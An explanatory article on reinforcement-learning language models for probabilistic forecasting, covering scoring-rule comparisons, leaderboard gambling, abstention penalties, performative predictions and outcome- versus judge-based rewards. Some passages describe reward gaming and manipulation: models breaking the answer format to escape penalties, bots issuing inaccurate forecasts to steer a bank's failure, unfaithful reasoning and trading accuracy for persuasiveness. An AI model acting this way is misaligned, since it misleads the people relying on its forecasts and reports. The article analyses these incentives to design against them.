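In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues compared five strictly proper rules, leaving out both the division and the drift penalty. They trained GPT-OSS-120B separately under each rule on 7,076 resolved questions about politics, economics, science, sport and other news, then tested each version on 965 more. Only the rule varied, and every version had the same setup, including the starting model, the questions, the 200 training steps and the eight answers per question.

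| Training rule | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

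Always forecasting 28.5%, the overall share of Yes answers, would have scored 0.204. Training roughly doubled the original model's lead over that simple forecast under every rule except Beta(8,8), which helped less. Brier training improved the score by 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.031. The best four rules differ by only about 0.003.

Calibration varied more. The original model seldom gave low probabilities, and all the trained versions gave them much more often, which suits questions that mostly resolve No. Calibration hardly improved under Beta(8,8), perhaps because that rule gives little incentive to report honest probabilities near 0 or 1.

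Turtel and colleagues also applied the BIN model, which separates bias, information and noise. Under every rule, reducing bias gave the largest estimated gain, though only by a small margin for Beta(8,8). So the models probably learned, in part, that questions made from news stories usually resolve No. This is useful on similar questions but could hurt on a set where half the answers are Yes.

The rest of the gain had different sources under the two most familiar rules. Added information lowered the original Brier score by an estimated 3.7% under Brier training and 1.3% under logarithmic training. Noise reduction lowered it by an estimated 0.4% under Brier training and 2.6% under logarithmic training. The difference matters to a developer who plans to combine several answers, since combining them reduces noise anyway. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained version's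 score from 0.165 to 0.161 and the log-trained version's from 0.165 to 0.163.

These differences are uncertain because most of them come from a single training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier training three times each, the order reversed. The average Brier score was 0.1651 after logarithmic training and 0.1662 after Brier training, and the AUCs were identical. Scores across the six runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider range than the gap between the best four rules in the table. Logarithmic training still gave better calibration on average (0.043 against 0.066), although one of its three runs was no better than the Brier runs. The contrast between information and noise also held in the repeated runs.

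Even that contrast may not come directly from the rules. The two versions that gained the most information, trained with Brier and Beta(8,8), also wrote the longest answers, so they may have found more in the articles because they reasoned for longer. Nobody knows why those rules led to longer answers. The experiment also used only one model and one set of training settings, and those settings may have suited some rules better than others.

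Any of the best four rules seems reasonable for a developer, with a slight preference for the logarithmic score if calibration matters most. The division by spread deserves much more attention, because it worsened the Brier score by about 0.09 in the experiment by Ye, Zhang and colleagues. That is a far larger effect than the choice among the four rules, even allowing for the longer scale they used. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which uses a Brier reward to train models to state their confidence, also leaves out the division because it can magnify trivial differences between scores.

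### Gambling for first place

A developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps only the top scorer encourages overconfident forecasts, just as a prize for first place does.

Suppose a contest has 100 questions that all depend on one election, which parties A and B are equally likely to win. Each event has a 90% chance if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins. An honest forecaster gives every event 50% and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler assumes that A will win and says 90% every time. The gambler's expected Brier score is

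- if A wins: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09
- if B wins: 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73.

The gambler averages 0.41, much worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25, but still scores better half the time. If another contestant bets on B, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly finish first instead of the honest forecaster.

Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning the contest rather than the chance that each answer was right. It's unclear whether AI systems do this, since their answers are often too inconsistent to amount to a single bet. But the problem can arise without a system planning anything. If some versions of a model happen to lean towards A and others towards B, the ones that leaned the right way will rank higher on a leaderboard.

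GRPO takes the difference between each answer's score and the group's average, then divides it by the spread of scores in the group. If a group has only two answers and their scores differ, the better one gets a fixed positive update and the other an equal negative one, however close the scores were. When an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 99% scores better than an honest 70% seven times in ten, so these updates favor the exaggerated forecast on average.

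The grader needs more elections, because adding questions about the same one only moves the gambler's score closer to 0.09 or 0.73. With ten elections, each with its own 100 questions, the gambler has about a 5% chance of picking the eight or more winners needed to beat the honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods and moving the information cut-off each time, so that any one big event is unknown in only one of them. They also suggest reporting how much scores vary along with the average, as financial analysts do for a fund's returns. The honest forecaster's score wouldn't vary between elections, while the gambler's would be 0.32 above or below its average.

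Another remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts. The honest forecaster would say 90% if A wins and 10% if B wins, and would score about 0.09 either way, so the gambler would have no advantage. Organizers can also divide prize money in proportion to a proper score instead of giving it all to the winner, though a leaderboard will still rank one forecaster first.

### When guessing pays

The grading rule can also change whether a system answers at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models guess when uncertain partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Even a random date has a small chance of being right,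 so under this rule a guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. A system whose answer has a probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p)c

from giving it. This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the grader sets c/(1 + c) equal to t, which gives

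c = t/(1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues give 2 points for 75%, but a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 67%.) They propose stating the threshold in the instructions to tell the system how much certainty the test requires.

A single threshold teaches a model when to answer but not how confident to sound, since an answer with a 76% chance earns the same as one with a 99% chance. The grader can fix this by having the system state its confidence, p, and averaging the results over every threshold from 0 to 100%. To keep the penalties finite, let a correct answer earn 1 − t at each threshold and a wrong one lose t. The system counts as having answered at every threshold below p, so it earns p − p²/2 in total if it was right and loses p²/2 if it was wrong. Both amounts are exactly half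 of

correctness − (p − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this combination to train models that give an answer and a confidence together, and report that both accuracy and calibration improved.

The reward needs a correctness term as well as the Brier score, because with the Brier score alone a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence in it. With both terms, an honest model expects a reward of p² from an answer that has a probability p of being right, so it does best by choosing the likeliest answer. The logarithmic score is also a proper rule, but it doesn't work in place of the Brier score. Under it, an answer with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.30, while the absurd answer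 at 0% gets zero. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the proof behind the method covers only a particular class of proper rules.

Later work extends this kind of reward to the wording of answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) rewards a model when the confidence it expresses in each sentence matches its internal confidence. That reward alone could favour a model that is consistently certain and wrong, so the method adds a Brier-based reward for confidence that matches the facts and another reward for correct answers.

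Forecasters have less reason to say "I don't know", because they can report the base rate. But a contest that allows skipping has to give a skipped question some score. If that score is a Brier score of 0.16, a well-calibrated bot will skip every question where its probability p is between 20% and 80%, because its expected score from answering, p(1 − p), is worse than 0.16. Its published record will then contain only confident forecasts. ForecastBench uses a better rule for market questions. It fills in the crowd's forecast when a bot skips, so the bot gains by skipping only where it expects to do worse than the crowd.

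In training, giving an answer that the scoring software can't read is equivalent to skipping the question. Zero is the best possible result under the sign-reversed Brier score, so if unreadable answers scored zero, the model would learn to break the format every time. Turtel and colleagues gave unreadable answers −1 under the Brier score and −8 under the logarithmic score, which is at least as bad as the score for the worst valid forecast.

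### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proofs that a scoring rule is proper assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the forecast does affect the outcome, honest forecasts generally no longer get the best expected score.

Suppose a widely read bot forecasts whether a bank will fail, and depositors withdraw their money when the forecast is high. If the bot forecasts p, the chance of failure becomes 20% plus half of p. Only a forecast of 40% is still accurate after depositors react, because 20% plus half of 40% is 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast a fixed point. Its expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the bot forecasts 0% instead, the chance of failure drops to 20% and the expected score is 0.20. Lower Brier scores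 are better, so the bot can expect a better score from the inaccurate forecast of 0% than from the accurate forecast of 40%.

The reason is in the formula for the expected Brier score,

(p − f)² + f(1 − f),

where f is the chance of failure. The second term is normally out of the forecaster's control, but here the forecast changes f, so the bot can accept a larger error in exchange for a more predictable outcome. The logarithmic score reduces the problem without removing it, because calling something impossible is so risky under that rule. The bot's best report is then about 18%, and the bank fails about 29% of the time.

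In this example the dishonest forecast at least makes the bank safer. Now suppose the chance of failure is 30% plus half of p. The fixed point is 60%, but the best report under the Brier score is 100%, which raises the chance of failure to 80%. A small change in how nervous depositors are has changed the best report from false reassurance to a false alarm that makes the bank more likely to fail.

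Oesterheld and colleagues show that if there are only two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, a grader can design a scoring rule that makes the best report as close as desired to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is accurate once people have reacted to it. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. Requiring honesty may not be enough, because there can be several fixed points. If depositors stay calm after a forecast of 5% but panic after one of 90%, both forecasts could be accurate, and a scoring rule that favours one does so for reasons unrelated to the depositors' interests.

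Training on old questions doesn't directly reward a model for influencing outcomes, because the outcomes were settled before it made its forecasts. The danger is greater if a company trains its system on live forecasts that customers read and act on. One precaution is to keep a random sample of forecasts secret until the questions resolve and to train only on those. The company would still have to decide separately whether to publish a forecast that could start a bank run.

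### Rewarding outcomes or reasoning

The reward in the five-rule experiment depended only on the final probability and the outcome, not on the reasoning. Training therefore reinforces a forecast based on a poor argument if it turns out right by luck. When an event doesn't happen, training discourages a sound forecast of 70% relative to more confident forecasts that it wouldn't. The luck cancels out over enough questions, but it slows learning.

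Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much accuracy falls when a model trains on random outcomes instead of true answers. The test used school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, Levy treated each answer as a probability and replaced it with a random 0 or 100, as if it were a forecasting question that had resolved. A small model got about 75% of the problems right when trained on the true answers and about 65% when trained on the random outcomes, which was no better than a model rewarded only for using the right format.

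On real forecasting questions, Levy's outcome-trained models ended up predicting 50% every time. Training on Polymarket prices instead worked much better, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets having kept GRPO's division by spread and says that this weakens the results for outcome-based training. Turtel and colleagues have since succeeded with outcomes alone, using a much larger model, so the failure probably had more to do with Levy's small models and training method than with training on outcomes. Market prices are a less noisy target, but a model trained on them learns to match traders' forecasts even when the traders are all wrong.

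An outcome reward can teach a model to find and use evidence better, as well as how to choose a number. Ye, Zhang and colleagues collected the articles that their model had found before and after training and gave both sets to other models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model forecast slightly better from the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016 in Brier score. Given the same articles, the trained model beat its original version by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from making better use of what it read, although its searches also improved without anyone grading them.

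An outcome reward doesn't teach a model to explain its forecasts honestly. The model gets the same score if it writes a tidy argument and then gives a number it reached another way. Bereket and Leskovec warn that well-calibrated predictions don't necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty in the preceding text. A company that has to defend a particular forecast needs that text to be accurate, but a model trained only on outcomes may give good probabilities and a poor record of how it reached them.

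A reward from judges who read the reasoning has roughly the opposite strengths to one based on outcomes. Judges can score a forecast immediately, even for a question about 2040, and can mark a forecast of 70% as too high without waiting for hundreds of outcomes. But the model learns to produce whatever the judges approve of, so it also picks up their hindsight bias and their taste for long, confident explanations. More training won't fix this, because a judge who overestimates the probability of dramatic events by ten points will keep doing so, whereas luck in the outcomes averages out over 10,000 questions.

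None of these experiments compared the two rewards directly, but *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues) suggests a way to combine them. It proves that adding penalties to a forecasting score leaves the best policy unchanged as long as some forecaster with the best possible score can avoid every penalty, and it uses this result to justify penalties for badly formatted answers. The same argument should cover other simple checks, such as whether the system searched for recent news or cited articles that exist, because an excellent forecaster can pass them without changing its probability. It doesn't cover scores for how convincing the reasoning is, because the most accurate forecast may come with an unconvincing argument, and a model could then gain by giving up some accuracy for a more convincing one.
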